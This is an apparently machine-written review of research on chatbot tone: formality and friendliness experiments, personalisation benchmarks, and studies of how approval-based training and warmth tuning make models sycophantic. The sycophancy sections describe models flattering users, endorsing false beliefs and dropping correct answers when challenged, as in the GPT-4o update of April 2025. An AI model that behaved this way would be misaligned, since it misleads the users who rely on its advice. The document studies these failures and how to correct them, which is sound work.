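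Studies of agents also suggest that users judge results better when they can check them. The readers who approved failed customer-service tasks could not see the shop's records, whereas the simulated users in PersonaCUABench judged success better once they had seen what had changed on the site. Users can check the answers to many everyday requests themselves. They can run a spreadsheet formula on a row whose total they already know, or subtract 45 minutes and then 20 from the time of their train. They can also check an answer by following a link to its source, but the workers in the planted-error experiment were no less confident when the link was bad. Evidence that takes a click and some reading may have little effect on a rating given seconds later.

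People also do not always use the evidence they are given. In another part of their study, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked the annotators to judge, as if they were the user, whether the assistant's last answer was satisfactory. The annotators knew what the user had meant but did not see the reference answer. They were generally more lenient than the simulated user, and accepted 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected. Among the cases where the simulated user was stricter, the researchers found six answers that looked satisfactory but conflicted with the meaning the annotators had been given.

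## Formal and casual wording: experiments that change only the style

The direct apology and the formulaic one in *UXBench* came from replies that also differed in other ways, so comparing them cannot show whether wording matters. It is hard to vary only the wording, because rewording an answer easily adds or removes something useful.

### How to measure formality

According to register theory, people adapt their language to the situation, including who is taking part, how they know each other, whether they are speaking or typing, and what they want from the exchange. *Chatbots language design* (Chaves, Egbert and colleagues, 2021) explains that people also adapt ordinary grammar, such as how often they use pronouns. A program can therefore describe a register by counting grammatical features.

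One formula from linguistics turns such counts into a formality score. Cox (2024), in *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging*, used it to write formal and casual versions of a chatbot's script:

F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

Each term is the percentage of words of that kind. The first four kinds make a text explicit, while a casual text relies more on words like "this" and "later", which make sense only in context.

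Here is one invented answer in two registers. "Payment of the fine is possible at the town hall" has ten words, nine from the first group and one verb, so F is (90 − 10 + 100) / 2, or 90. "You can go and pay the fine at town hall" also has ten words. Five are from the first group, four are from the second, and "and" doesn't count, so F is (50 − 40 + 100) / 2, or 55. Single sentences give extreme scores. In longer English texts, phone conversations score about 36 and informational writing about 61.

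Neither sentence is rude or contains slang. The formula leaves out punctuation and counts a slang noun the same as a technical one, so it misses some of what people would call casual.

### Tourist information in two registers

Chaves and colleagues started with answers that three experienced staff from the visitor center in Flagstaff, Arizona, gave to tourists' questions over Facebook Messenger. The researchers then edited the answers until their grammar resembled that of DailyDialog, a collection of conversations written for people learning English. For example, they changed "There are $2 off coupons inside the visitor center behind the desk" to "The visitor center has $2 off coupons you can get."

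The editing made the answers more like speech. The staff's original answers had 2 to 12 contractions per 1,000 words, and the edited versions had 22 to 31. First-person pronouns rose from 11–18 per 1,000 words to 38–42. (The paper gives these rates per 10,000 words, but that would make only about 2% of the words nouns, so they must be per 1,000.) But the original answers and DailyDialog did not differ significantly on the researchers' own measure of formality, so the experiment is about register more broadly, rather than formality specifically.

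The researchers told 178 people that the answers came from a chatbot. For each question, participants saw both versions and chose the one they thought was more appropriate for a tourist assistant, was more credible, or gave a better experience. They generally preferred the staff's original answers on all three criteria.

Chaves and colleagues conclude that a chatbot in the wrong register risks losing credibility. But participants may also have preferred the original answers because the researchers' edits made the others awkward. In a separate check, 88 people rated a random sample of answers on how natural, meaningful, complete and well written they were. They gave negative ratings to 16% of the edited answers and 11% of the originals. The difference was not significant on any of the four questions, but the main study used the 54 most heavily edited answers, where any awkwardness would probably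 be worse. The two versions also didn't always contain the same facts. The edited coupon answer leaves out that the coupons are behind the desk, although one participant in a follow-up session thought that detail was unnecessary.

Chaves and colleagues also used regression to find out which features drove the choices, but they seem to have misinterpreted some of the results. For each feature, the model uses its frequency in the original minus its frequency in the edited version. A negative coefficient should therefore always mean that people favoured the answer with more of the feature. The researchers read it that way for features the editing had reduced, but the opposite way for features it had increased. For example, they report that people disliked connecting words such as "however", but under the model as they describe it, the coefficient means that people liked them. In any case, the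 regression predicted individual choices only slightly better than always guessing the original.

They also conclude that register matters more than personal taste, because the regression dropped its variables for individual participants. But each participant made only nine choices per criterion, which is too few to learn much about anyone's taste.

### A chatbot that asks for medical history

Cox's thesis includes two experiments that Cox and Ooi first published in 2022. In the first, 187 people each looked at a screenshot of a chatbot helping someone find life insurance. The chatbot wrote either formally or casually, and it asked for the person's income, credit score or medical history. Cox and Ooi kept the meaning and politeness of the two scripts similar and avoided slang and emojis.

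In the second experiment, 156 people chatted with a working chatbot about flossing their teeth. The formal and casual versions asked identically worded questions and differed only in the surrounding text. The formal script had an F of 47.5 and the casual one 40.5, a modest difference on a scale where phone calls and informational writing are 25 points apart.

| Topic | Appropriate tone: casual | Appropriate tone: formal | Enjoyment: casual | Enjoyment: formal |
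|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (screenshot) | 5.60 | 5.69 | 4.33 | 4.56 |
| Credit score (screenshot) | 5.53 | 5.23 | 4.32 | 4.13 |
| Medical history (screenshot) | 4.26 | 5.72 | 3.94 | 4.10 |
| Flossing (live chat) | 5.70 | 5.67 | 4.45 | 4.42 |

All ratings are from 1 to 7. Formal wording clearly affected how appropriate the chatbot seemed only when it asked for medical history. It also made the chatbot seem more competent there (5.40 against 4.56). The formal chatbot did not score higher for medical history than for income, so people seem to have penalised the casual tone rather than rewarded the formal one. But they expected to be about equally reluctant to disclose their medical history to either version (3.48 for formal and 3.51 for casual).

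In the live chat, only the warmth ratings differed significantly, and they favoured the casual version (5.31 against 4.71). The chat was about flossing, a much less sensitive subject than the medical history in the screenshots, so the comparison does not establish that style matters less in real use.

Two coders who did not know which version each person had used rated the answers of the 112 participants who did not floss every day. Users of the formal version described more specific obstacles to flossing and more practical ways to overcome them, mainly because they gave fewer useless answers such as "yes" or "I don't know". Their answers were not longer on average. A dentist's office that compared the two versions by user ratings would have seen no difference or picked the casual one for its warmth, even though the casual one collected worse information. Cox suggests that users mirror the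 effort the chatbot seems to make, so vaguer prompts lead to vaguer replies.

### A friendly guide and a curt one

Style can also affect whether users complete a task. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had 312 people in the United States use NAVI, a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, to find an embassy on a map of an unfamiliar city. The researchers randomly assigned 155 people to a friendly version of NAVI and 157 to a direct one. Users had up to eight minutes and had to send at least three messages before choosing one of 15 buildings. Nobody told them whether their choice was correct. The experiment is one of the few to vary style while measuring satisfaction and success separately, though friendliness is not the same as informality, since a reply can be both friendly and formal.

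| | Friendly | Direct | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the conversation (19 to 133) | 101.9 | 95.9 | 6.0 (2.3 to 9.7) |
| Found the embassy | 76% | 62% | 14 percentage points (4 to 24) |
| "Natural and human-like" (1 to 7) | 5.12 | 4.92 | Not significant |
| Helped solve the task (1 to 7) | 6.16 | 5.98 | Not significant |

The effect on satisfaction was modest. If we picked one user of each version at random, the user of the friendly one would be more satisfied about 60% of the time. The questionnaire may also have favoured friendliness, because psychologists designed it for conversations between people. Users had to say whether NAVI wanted to get to know them and whether they and NAVI could laugh together easily. The two versions did not differ significantly on the plainer question of whether NAVI had helped.

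The effect on success is larger, but tone may not be the cause. To follow NAVI's route, users needed details that it could give only when asked, such as which of several churches was the right one (the tallest). The direct version was instructed to be curt and not to suggest any follow-up or clarification. The friendly version was free to suggest both, and was instructed to patiently repeat the directions from the beginning if the user got confused. It could also offer local tips. A user who reached the wrong church might therefore have got more help from the friendly version, regardless of its tone. Users of the two versions sent a similar number of messages, which suggests that the friendly one did not simply prompt more questions, though it may have prompted better ones.

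Derner and colleagues found no tradeoff between satisfaction and success, since the version that users liked more also worked better. But within the sample, satisfaction was hardly related to success. Users who found the embassy were 2.3 points more satisfied than those who did not, after adjusting for style, gender and how often they used chatbots. The confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 6.2, so a link as strong as the effect of style is still possible. A weak link is unsurprising, because a user who chose the wrong castle and then the wrong building could still leave the conversation satisfied.

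The divergence is clearer among frequent chatbot users. For each step up a seven-point scale of chatbot use, satisfaction rose by 2.6 points, while the odds of finding the embassy fell by about 15%. The researchers suspect that frequent users relied too much on NAVI and checked the map too little.

A third group of 158 people clicked through eight written instructions instead of using a chatbot. They found the embassy more often than users of either version. Derner and colleagues attribute this to the effort of holding a conversation when the map and a few instructions are enough. But the instructions also included all the details that NAVI gave only when asked, so the comparison is weak evidence about chatbots that volunteer what the user needs.

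### A fixed weight or a match?

Results like these have two possible interpretations. Formality might have its own weight, like speech recognition in the PARADISE equations, so that a more formal tone would raise or lower satisfaction by about the same amount in every situation. Or users might prefer wording that suits the situation, in which case a formal tone could raise satisfaction in one conversation and lower it in another.

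Most of the experiments cannot show whether people prefer a style because it suits the setting or because they like it everywhere. Chaves and colleagues tested only tourist information. Their participants may have preferred the original answers because those answers suited a tourist office, or because they like compact, informative writing in any setting. Separating the two explanations would require testing both registers in another setting, such as a hotel reception desk, to see whether the preference reversed. NAVI also had only one task.

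Cox's screenshots varied both style and situation. Averaged over the three topics, formal wording raised perceived appropriateness by about 0.4 points. An equation that ignored the topic would use this average as the weight of formality, although formal wording raised the score by 1.5 points for medical history and had no clear effect for the other two topics. This favours the second interpretation. One participant who saw the casual chatbot ask about income said, "Friendly is fine if I'm buying clothes but not when discussing finances." Other participants evidently minded less, since the casual version scored well on that topic overall.

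It is hard to say exactly what the wording has to match, but perhaps people expect formality when a topic is both medical and private. Formality brought no benefit for credit scores, which Cox chose because a survey had found them highly sensitive, so sensitivity alone is not enough. Health alone is not enough either, given the ratings for flossing. The evidence is limited to about 30 people per version of the screenshot and one script for each.

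Appropriateness ratings also have a weakness as evidence, because asking whether a tone is appropriate already means asking whether it matches the situation. Enjoyment is closer to overall satisfaction, and differences in enjoyment were small for every topic. The experiments therefore give more support to the idea that people notice a mismatch than to the idea that it spoils the conversation for them.

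Comparing studies gives some further support for matching. NAVI's users were more satisfied with a sociable guide, but participants in *Understanding User Preferences of Voice Assistant Answer Structures* (2024) said that a voice assistant answering questions about their own health data should be technical and efficient rather than social. The study tested three answer styles with 82 people. If someone asked how far they had walked yesterday, the three answers might be "5 kilometres", "Distance: 5 kilometres" and "You walked 5 kilometres yesterday". Participants strongly preferred full sentences and considered them efficient, even though they took the longest on average. They may have seemed efficient because a listener can understand a complete sentence without having to work out what a bare number refers to. But the two studies differed in their participants, tasks and questions, and people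 who say they don't want an assistant to be social might still rate a friendly one higher after using it.

### Scoring the match to a person

Two recent benchmarks give simulated users their own preferences and score how well an assistant adapts to them. A fixed reward for formal or casual wording would not work if the right wording depends on the situation and the user.

For *LikeBench*, Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote detailed profiles of 50 imaginary users, covering personality, interests and conversation style. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played each user in ten sessions of five turns. The assistant never saw the profile and had to infer the user's tastes from the conversation. After each reply, the simulated user scored it from 1 to 5 on up to seven qualities. One was formality matching, or whether the reply fit the user's register, slang and use of emojis. Others included reply length,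 humour and how well explanations suited the user's knowledge.

| Model | Formality matching | Length fit | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.04 | 3.49 | 3.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.83 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.34 | 3.65 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.46 | 3.78 | 3.39 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.45 | 2.31 | 2.87 |

The best and worst models differed more in formality matching and length than in the other five qualities. Models with better memory were not always more likable. When asked to list what they had learned about the user, Qwen3 was right 93% of the time and DeepSeek R1 86%, but DeepSeek R1's average likability score was 28% higher. As the models got to know the user, their scores mostly rose over the first three sessions and fell over the next three, and even GPT-5 showed practically no improvement over all ten.

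The overall score is a plain average of the scores for each quality that applies to a reply, so formality counts as much as knowledge when both apply. The researchers chose this weighting, and the benchmark cannot show whether real users would agree with it. The same language model wrote the user's messages and scored the replies. Rahman and colleagues checked the results by reading conversations for five of the 50 profiles and found that the scores agreed well with human judgement, but they give no figures for the agreement.

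The benchmark also partly assumes that users want an assistant to write the way they do. Someone who types "hey whats up w my blood test" may not want the answer in the same style. Matching the user and matching the situation would then require different replies, and a single score for formality matching cannot show which of the two an assistant failed to match.

MemPABench, from October 2026, partly accounts for the situation by giving its simulated users separate settings for work and personal life. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, based the four users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, changing names and places so that models could not recognise them. Each user has 14 preferences about how a personal agent should behave, including its tone, how much it explains and when it should ask before acting. Every preference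 has both a work and a personal setting, and these differ in 18 of the 56 cases. The users never state their settings outright but react to what the agent does over 99 sessions spanning four simulated months. Five of each user's settings also change during this time, for example after something the agent does has an unwanted consequence.

The agent then gets new tasks in which it must choose a setting, and it scores a point if it chooses the one on record. This turns a matter of taste into something like a correctness benchmark. The results below are averages over GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

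| Memory | Correct settings | Correct in both contexts, where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% |
| Notes in a file that the agent always reads | 59.2% | 14.4% |
| Three systems that search past conversations | 49.9–50.0% | 19.9–22.2% |

Random choice would get 45.2% of the settings right. The search systems hardly helped because they mostly retrieved the topics of earlier conversations. In a sample of cases, only 7 of their 334 results contained an applicable preference, compared with 60 of 111 for the notes. The notes helped the agent remember what a user liked but not where it applied. In 26.9% of the cases where the two contexts called for different settings, the agent used one context's setting in both. An agent like this might learn from work that a user wants short, businesslike messages and then write to them that way about a family birthday.

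These scores measure whether an agent can follow a set of preferences, not whether real people have such preferences or mind much when an agent gets them wrong. The researchers took most of the settings from television scripts and filled in the rest themselves. The simulated users rated the agent somewhat higher when it kept notes (about 3.6 out of 5, against 3.2 to 3.4 without memory), but the researchers had told them what to prefer.

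When Li and colleagues gave the agent the user's current setting, it selected the right one at least 96% of the time. Developers could therefore avoid much of the guesswork by asking users what they want. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2024) had information workers set the level of formality themselves, and Derner and colleagues recommend letting users choose a style over inferring it from their gender. But an agent that selects the right setting may still not follow it. For five of the settings, including terse replies and hidden reasoning, the agent followed a correctly selected setting well in only 60% of cases, compared with 95% for the others. In one case, it correctly chose to hide its reasoning but then gave three reasons for the date it had picked.

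## Products tuned to user approval: when pleasing users costs accuracy

An assistant that writes too formally or explains too much can still be right. But training an assistant on users' approval may also reward sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at the expense of accuracy or good advice. To test this, researchers have to change a single assistant and measure the effect on both approval and accuracy.

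### How approval changes answers

User approval influences the later stages of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains a model on examples of ideal replies and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several sources score each one, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some scores measure correctness or safety, and others measure whether users like the reply. To score approval, developers often have people choose between pairs of replies and fit a reward model to their choices, commonly with the Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses for its rankings.

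Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how this process can make errors more common. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In an idealised version of the training,

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β is how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards.

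Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds. Before training, the model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80%. Raters compare agreeing replies with correcting ones. Those who notice the error always choose the correction, while those who miss it choose the agreeing reply 80% of the time because it is more pleasant. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the following results for these invented numbers.

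| Raters who notice the error | Comparisons the agreeing reply wins | Model agrees after training, β = 1 | Model agrees after training, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 39% | 62% |
| 50% | 40% | 14% | 10% |

Training leaves the error rate unchanged when 37.5% of raters notice the error. If fewer notice, training makes the error more common, and stronger training increases it further. This is a realistic danger because people often miss errors in fluent answers. But a model that almost never agreed with the false belief before training would change little, because this kind of training only shifts probability among replies the model already gives.

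Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user above correction. They used factual questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each question, they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Corrections scored higher on most questions, so optimising for these reward models does not make every answer more sycophantic.

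Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the request also rates the reply, because someone with a false belief is likely to approve of a reply that confirms it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect this kind of rating.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave two accounts of an update that went wrong in this way. According to the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive and effective. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. According to the second, the update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

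Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, the new version generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The small number of users who tried it also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

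The company released the update on 24 and 25 April. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version had been trained to earn thumbs-ups. In its first account, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A user whose business plan ChatGPT calls brilliant may press thumbs-up at once and regret it months later, after the trial has ended.

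The episode shows that user approval can diverge from good advice, but it is incomplete evidence of a tradeoff with correctness. OpenAI did not publish the accuracy of the two versions or publicly test which change was responsible. The good offline results suggest that answers in areas such as mathematics and coding did not get much worse. As with Llama 4 Maverick, the evidence that a version pleased users is stronger than the evidence about any loss of accuracy.

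Not all users objected to sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of ChatGPT. One user complained that they couldn't trust its evaluations because it answered "You're correct" whenever they pushed back. Others welcomed the validation, and some compared it to established methods in psychotherapy.

### Do people prefer an assistant that agrees with them?

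Anthropic's early study *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found that five assistants were sycophantic on four kinds of writing task, and that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Later experiments varied sycophancy directly.

For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with another person and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what the user had done and the other did not. Users of the endorsing version rated its replies 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more willing to use it again. They also became about one point more convinced that they had been in the right, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

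In another experiment, 804 people read a reply to an imagined conflict. The reply either endorsed or disapproved, and the researchers separately varied whether its style was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Endorsement raised the quality rating by 0.64 points, while style had no significant effect on it.

These experiments did not include a neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may come from people's dislike of disapproval. They also concerned advice about personal conflicts, where accuracy is hard to define. Users of a Reddit forum had judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had established who was at fault in the real ones, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

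In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used standing instructions to give GPT-5.4-mini three personas: an objective one, which put accuracy before agreement, and two sycophantic ones, soft and hard. They compared these with a baseline that had no added instructions. One test measured how often the model agreed with a user's stated view on questions about language research. Another measured its accuracy on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers.

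| Persona | Agreed with the user's view | Accuracy under repeated challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned people to one of the four personas. In one study, 200 people debated topics such as the four-day working week. In the other, 198 received feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The two sycophantic personas did not do significantly better than the baseline. GPT-5.6-Sol scored the final emails and found no significant difference in quality.

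Accuracy and satisfaction appear to trade off between the baseline and the objective persona. The model was the same, participants were assigned at random, and the instructions that raised accuracy by 22 points also lowered satisfaction. The hard-sycophantic persona, by contrast, was 51 points less accurate with no detectable gain in approval, although a small gain could have gone unnoticed with only about 50 people per persona in each study.

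Even the first half of this result has another explanation. The objective persona had instructions to point out problems in users' reasoning, so people may have disliked the frequent criticism rather than the accuracy. They also had little chance to benefit from the accuracy, since the policy topics had no right answers. An assistant that held firm on facts but criticised opinions less might have done well on both measures.

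When people can compare assistants, many still choose the sycophantic one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than participants who chose another chatbot to say that their choice had given the most useful advice.

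People can have this preference even when they notice the flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than the others. However, it is easier to recognise that an assistant is agreeable than that it is wrong.

Users can also prefer a less sycophantic chatbot when they have a task to complete. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. They rated the less sycophantic one higher for offering alternative ideas, helping them improve at the task and keeping them engaged. But they did not notice when the more sycophantic one had misled them. One participant rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had corrected a misconception they still held.

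### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 caused the opposite problem. The new model scored higher on benchmarks than GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT at the same time, but many users asked for GPT-4o back, and some complained that GPT-5 was cold. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and later that month it made GPT-5 warmer.

ChatGPT also began to offer preset personalities, as OpenAI had promised after the April withdrawal. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was warmer by default and added more personalities. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

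The users who protested were clearly less satisfied with GPT-5, even though it scored higher on benchmarks than GPT-4o. Its greater accuracy may not be the reason, because the two models differed in many other ways, and these users had lost an assistant they were used to and had not been asked first. The protesters were also not a random sample of ChatGPT's users, so nobody can tell from the complaints how many people preferred GPT-5 and kept quiet.

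The evidence on formality supports letting users pick a personality instead of imposing one tone on everyone. But a user who picks a friendly setting presumably expects it to change only the tone of the answers. Whether it also changes their content depends on how the developer makes the assistant friendly.

### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o) to be warmer and measured how their answers changed. They published the study in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The 2025 preprint had a less cautious title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

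The researchers took 1,617 user-donated conversations containing 3,667 ChatGPT replies. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply as if talking to a trusted friend, adding empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings while keeping every fact unchanged. They then trained the five models on the rewritten replies.

The models answered questions from four tests before and after the training. The share of wrong answers rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions (MedQA), 8.4 on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia (TriviaQA). All four averages are below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract.

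The researchers also added statements to the questions. For example, a user might say they felt down about everything and thought the Earth was flat. The researchers used several regressions to estimate how much more often the warm models were wrong than the originals.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
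| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sycophancy explains only part of the loss in accuracy, because the warm models' error rate was 7.4 points higher even when the user had expressed no belief for them to agree with. Developers could also have missed this loss in standard tests, because the warm models did about as well as before on MMLU and a set of mathematics problems, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

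Any further training can harm a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five (Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o) on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower. The warm models also gave shorter replies than the originals, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

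The cold control makes it unlikely that the training procedure alone caused the errors in these models. It is weaker evidence that warmth caused them, because the cold replies were also direct and concise. If practice at being direct improves accuracy, that practice could have hidden some harm from the training itself.

### A control with the tone left alone

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source. They used it to train two copies each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a similarly small DeepSeek-R1 model, one on warm rewrites and the other on the original replies, which provided the missing control. The shares of correct answers, averaged over the three models, were as follows.

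| Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |

The models became less accurate, but the warm rewriting did not add to the average drop in accuracy. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a mismatch between training on long conversations and testing mostly on single questions.

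The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on models with at least 32 billion parameters, with about a tenth as many conversations. Smaller models may lose more accuracy from any retraining, as Llama 8B did on MMLU, and this could mask an effect of tone. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which leave a model little room for a comforting half-truth, whereas the *Nature* study asked for free text. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test could hardly have shown a decline in resistance to the user's view, because the three models resisted only 4% to 6% of the time even before training.

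Telling a model to be warm can lower its accuracy without any retraining, so a mismatch in training data can't explain that loss. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm, using the wording from the *Nature* study, its score on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. The same instructions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on medical reasoning from 43.4% to 21.7% but raised its score on mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found that instructions caused smaller and less consistent losses than training did.

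So warmth can cause errors, at least with some models and methods. Neither study tested the more capable models of late 2026, so it remains uncertain how large the effect is and whether it occurs in those models.

### Can developers train tone and accuracy separately?

The simplest way to keep warmth from reducing accuracy is for an assistant to be warm only where warmth is useful. Shi and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions on GPT-4o-mini, and it scored best on TriviaQA when told to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts.

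They then tried the same idea in training. They collected 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions and had GPT-4o write two replies to each. One reply was always warm, while the other was direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The table shows how the trained models differed from the originals. Honesty here means that a model does not contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

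| Model | TriviaQA, always warm | Honesty, always warm | Honesty, tone varied by task | Empathy score, always warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 points | −23 points | −8 points | +0.14 |
| Qwen3 8B | −3 points | −9 points | +20 points | −0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 points | −13 points | −6 points | +0.09 |

The always-warm models kept nearly all their factual accuracy, and Shi and colleagues conclude that suitable training data prevents most of the damage. But their models also gained little warmth by this measure of empathy, which had risen by 0.81 for Llama and 0.94 for DeepSeek after training on the larger set of warm conversations. The always-warm models mostly scored better on the researchers' own measures of empathy, which the researchers consider more reliable. The study had no version with a neutral tone for comparison, and because the training data resembled the tests,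 practice may have offset a loss of accuracy caused by warmth.

The honesty scores are a reason not to make a model warm in every task. All three always-warm models became less honest under pressure, and all three scored better when their tone varied by task. A model can evidently remain accurate on trivia and still become less likely to state what it believes under pressure.

Other evidence suggests that warmth need not weaken other qualities. People using the friendly version of NAVI found the embassy more often than those using the curt one, though the friendly version also had more freedom to help. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a training method that made every model tested both warmer and safer. The method also lowered their MMLU scores modestly, so the result does not show that warmth has no drawbacks.

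Developers could also correct the approval signal. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. Pleasant replies that correct the user would not be penalised. They prove that, in their idealised setting, the right penalty stops training from making the model more sycophantic while changing the result of training as little as possible. In the antibiotics example with 10% of raters noticing, the penalty would cancel the agreeing reply's advantage and leave the model agreeing 20% of the time, as it did before training.

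The penalty requires a program that can detect agreement with a false belief, which is difficult because users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral reply can be hard to distinguish from a mild endorsement. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, training may teach the model to exploit them. Shapira and colleagues have not tested how well their penalty preserves the other benefits of training on approval.
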